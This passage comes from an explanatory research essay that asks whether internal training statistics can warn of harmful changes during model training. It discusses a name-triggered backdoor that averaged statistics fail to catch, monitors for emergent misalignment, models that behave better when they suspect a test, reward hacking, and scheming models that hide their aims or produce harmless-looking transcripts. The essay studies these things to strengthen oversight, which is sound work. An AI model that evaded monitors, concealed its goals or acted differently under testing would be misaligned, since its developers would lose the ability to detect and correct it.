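| 100,000 poisoned examples | 0% | 230 | 194 |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 74% | 708 | 207 |

An explicit instruction to answer in German shifted the original model's activations by 736, about as much as the name Michael did in the backdoored model. With other names, the shifts in the two fine-tuned models differed by only 7 percent. If one prompt in a thousand mentioned Michael, the average shift in the backdoored model would rise from 207 to at most 207.5.

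The experiment is therefore a weak counterexample to the first premise and a strong one to the second. Something in the model did reorganize, but a statistic averaged over ordinary prompts would barely change. A related test of the weights was no more revealing. In models with five such backdoors, one for each of five languages, the main directions of the weight update in the layers examined were no closer to the languages' directions than random directions were.

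A statistic computed on the training batches would have a better chance of detecting the backdoor, because about one training example in 21 contained the name. The measurements of finished models don't show whether such a statistic would have changed as the backdoor formed. They do show that choosing a healthy run for comparison is a problem, because a developer who trained a separate model on the suspicious data alone would have seen nothing wrong with that model.

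### Four heads among thousands

Averaging can hide a change even when every input triggers it. Take a model with 60 layers of 64 attention heads, or 3,840 in total. Suppose that a harmful change makes four heads concentrate their attention, and each loses 1.5 nats of entropy. The mean over all heads then falls by

- 4 × 1.5 / 3,840 ≈ 0.0016 nats

If each head's entropy normally varies by 0.1 nats from one check to the next, independently of the others, the mean over all 3,840 heads varies by 0.1/√3,840, or about 0.0016 nats. The harmful change shifts the mean by about the same amount, so it would look like ordinary noise. In a real run, the noise in the mean would probably be larger, because a change in the data or the learning rate affects many heads at once.

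Logging the most extreme head instead of the mean helps detect a change in four heads only if one of them becomes the most extreme in the model. If the lowest entropy in the model is 0.05 nats and the four heads fall from 4 to 2.5 nats, the minimum doesn't change. The maximum attention logit has the same weakness.

If an engineer logged all 3,840 heads separately, a fall of 1.5 nats in one head would stand out, but so would harmless changes of that size. If each head had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing that much between checks through ordinary learning, about four heads would do so at each check.

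*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* provides the best evidence that a statistic can detect a change it wasn't designed to detect. Monitoring seven directions, chosen only because activations varied most along them, missed 18 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 percent of the safe ones. This was slightly better than monitoring the size of the activation change.

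These results are encouraging, but the runs were short and used narrow datasets, so most of the change in the dangerous runs came from harmful examples. During pretraining, harmful text would be a small part of each batch, and its effect on the activations would be mixed with the effects of the other text.

### Whether the warning comes before a test would

A whole-model statistic that isn't aimed at the misbehaviour will probably not give earlier warning than the trait monitor, whose median lead time was zero.

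A statistic that changes at the same time as the model's behaviour, with no lead time, can still be useful if engineers compute it more often than they test the model. If they run a behavioural test every 5,000 steps, a sudden change happens on average 2,500 steps before the next test. If the statistic reflects the change and is logged every 50 steps, the average delay is about 25 steps.

This advantage shrinks if the test is short enough to run at every saved checkpoint. A misalignment test with 400 answers of 600 tokens each produces 240,000 tokens. One training step of the largest *K2-Horizon* model processes about 34 million tokens, at roughly three times the computation per token. The test therefore takes about 0.2 percent as much computation as one training step, although generating text uses processors less efficiently and a second model has to grade the answers. Developers don't need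 a trigger for tests this short, but they could use one for tests that require experts or long agent tasks, which they can't repeat every few hundred steps.

Behavioural tests can also mislead because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Internal readings might avoid this weakness. The Transformer news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools indicated Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 percent of behavioural-test transcripts without writing this in its reasoning.

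*DANGERLENS* (2026) compared Qwen1.5 models with and without earlier training on harmful material. After safety training, the two groups refused harmful requests at nearly the same rates, but hazardous concepts were generally still more accessible inside the models with the earlier harmful training.

Both examples support looking inside models, but the *DANGERLENS* readout targeted eight kinds of hazard, and the Mythos Preview finding concerned a particular idea that researchers were looking for. Neither example shows that attention entropy or a weight norm would have changed. A behavioural test and an activation average would both have missed the German backdoor if the prompts did not contain the trigger.

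The timing argument is strongest for a change that later disappears. When Clarke and colleagues updated all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model instead of training a small adapter, the model learned the German backdoor in all nine runs, but in six it later stopped answering in German. Testing only the final model would have missed the behaviour in those six runs.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) raises a similar worry about scheming, in which a model pursues harmful goals and hides this from its developers. Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be substantially easier to detect at intermediate checkpoints than in a finished model that conceals it competently, but is very uncertain because nobody has yet seen such a model emerge from ordinary training.

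### Harmless events with the same reading

An engineer evaluating a proposed alarm should ask which harmless events would produce the same reading. For the statistics discussed so far, these could include a new induction head, a new writing style or a lower learning rate.

In fine-tuning experiments, Nghiem and colleagues found that most of the movement in their seven-dimensional trait space lay along a single axis. In the Llama and Gemma models, harmless training on mathematics and harmful training on medical advice moved the activations in nearly the same direction, though the harmful training moved them farther. Distance along the axis didn't reliably indicate misalignment, however, since two Llama runs ended equally far along it but gave misaligned answers 4 percent and 29 percent of the time. Only the full pattern across the seven traits distinguished the two runs, and a whole-model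 statistic discards that kind of detail.

Advocates want an alarm only to prompt a closer look, so they don't need to claim that it identifies the cause. That is reasonable if there are few enough alarms to investigate. In the earlier calculation for a single dangerous event in a long run, at most 2 percent of alarms were real, even with a rule that predicted loss spikes very well. A rule for safety-relevant changes would have to be far more selective or trigger a response that takes very little effort.

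### Larger models and new architectures

Even a well-tested alarm may stop working when developers change the model. Capping the attention logits makes their maximum much less informative, and router entropy varies widely among healthy models. Huang and colleagues conclude that each new kind of module in production training will need its own monitor, derived from how that module works.

The trait monitor failed on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model partly because of its statistical method, since a simpler linear version missed only about a third of the dangerous checkpoints. The monitor worked well without recalibration on Phi-4, a model of the same size.

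Recalibrating a monitor requires examples of what it should detect. A large run produces dozens of loss spikes, but dangerous changes are much rarer, so researchers have to create examples on purpose. When Nghiem and colleagues left all harmful-advice data out of the calibration, their monitor missed only 7.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the dangerous extreme-sports data, it missed 68 percent. The monitor generalized to new topics but depended heavily on clear examples of misalignment in the calibration data.

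Deliberately misaligned models also become less informative about more capable models as the gap in ability grows. Anthropic has trained such models and found that small changes to its production process don't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But it used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and it says Mythos Preview's much greater ability significantly limits its confidence that the findings carry over.

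### Whether a monitor needs a known fault

Huang and colleagues' method starts from a fault whose mechanism is understood. To apply it to deception, researchers would have to know which part of the training state deception changes first and what structure that change has. They have not agreed on a mechanism for deception or harmful aims. Partial answers, such as persona vectors, exist for narrower cases, but they lead to monitors for particular traits.

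The comparison with reactors fits this view better than it fits the proposal for statistics that aren't aimed at a particular failure. Engineers know how steel becomes brittle and what a growing crack sounds like, and they have a list of responses, such as lowering the reactor's power or heating the vessel to repair some of the damage. A crack sensor would not have warned of past nuclear disasters, which, as advocates themselves point out, came from causes such as operator error, flawed designs, failed cooling and earthquakes, not from embrittled vessels.

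Still, engineers sometimes discover an unknown fault through a general statistic. A slow rise in the gradient norm led the developers of OPEN-1B to a bug in their attention code, which is a precedent for what advocates propose. But engineers can check a gradient against its correct value, while developers investigating a suspicious change in a model's aims would have no correct set of aims to compare it with. They would have only behavioural tests and incomplete methods for interpreting the network.

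### What an alarm would lead to

The least expensive response to an alarm is to keep more checkpoints, since a false alarm would waste only storage. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, an alarm could have stopped the program from deleting the 19 or so checkpoints between two that the team kept for evaluation. Researchers could then have used them to find when a change began. For a 375-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, each copy takes about 750 gigabytes without the optimizer's state, so all 19 would need about 14 terabytes.

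Developers could also respond by running targeted evaluations, but most whole-model statistics don't indicate what to test. A drop in mean entropy, for example, could come from learning a new hacking skill or a new language. The loss-covariance method is more helpful because the leading eigenvector of its matrix shows which probe examples had losses that changed together. If most of them were questions about software flaws, developers would know to test hacking ability first. This works only if the probe set contains such questions.

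Pausing the run costs far more. On the cluster that trained the *Olmo 3* reasoning model, pausing for a day at each of the 51 false alarms in the earlier calculation would cost about $2.5 million, nearly as much as the model's entire development. So a pause makes sense only after closer tests confirm that something is wrong.

A measure can stop being informative when developers optimize it during training. *Stability as a Liability* (Meng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. When training stabilized internal statistics of the models' output, the models produced repetitive text even though the loss converged smoothly.

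### Current practice

In Anthropic's risk update, "training monitoring" means reviewing tasks and transcripts rather than tracking internal statistics. Before training, the company checks its reinforcement learning tasks for flaws that a model could exploit. During training, it monitors transcripts of the model's attempts, and it uses the same tools to filter data for supervised fine-tuning. In a test on known examples, this monitoring reliably detected the datasets that cause emergent misalignment and about 90 percent of the reward hacks.

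These results set a high standard for any internal statistic meant to do the same job. But the company also lists kinds of misalignment that the training data wouldn't reveal. In one, the examples look harmless individually but teach bad behaviour in combination, as in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues. In another, the model deliberately produces harmless-looking transcripts.

Anthropic also acknowledges that it did not know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first deployed the model internally. Training transcripts had shown loosely similar reward hacking, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real use. Another internal signal would have helped, but there is no evidence that a whole-model statistic would have provided one.

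Models mostly get closer testing when they reach a certain stage of development or level of ability. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy required capability tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a newer step, a 24-hour alignment review before Anthropic lets a model work more widely as an agent inside the company.

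The capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern what AI systems can do and how heavily people rely on them. One, for example, covers systems that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Under the policy, Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including training processes that conflict with the principles the company has set for its models. Internal training statistics could easily be included in these logs, but none of the thresholds or reviews depends on such a statistic. Other developers may have different practices, and any of them could respond to internal statistics without disclosing that they do.

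Apollo Research has proposed that outside experts examine whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. To limit how much confidential data a developer has to share, a pilot study could pick two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and examine only the training data between them. Finding such a pair requires testing many checkpoints, and an abrupt change in a whole-model statistic could suggest where to look first. If that suggestion was wrong, the study would need only a few extra tests.
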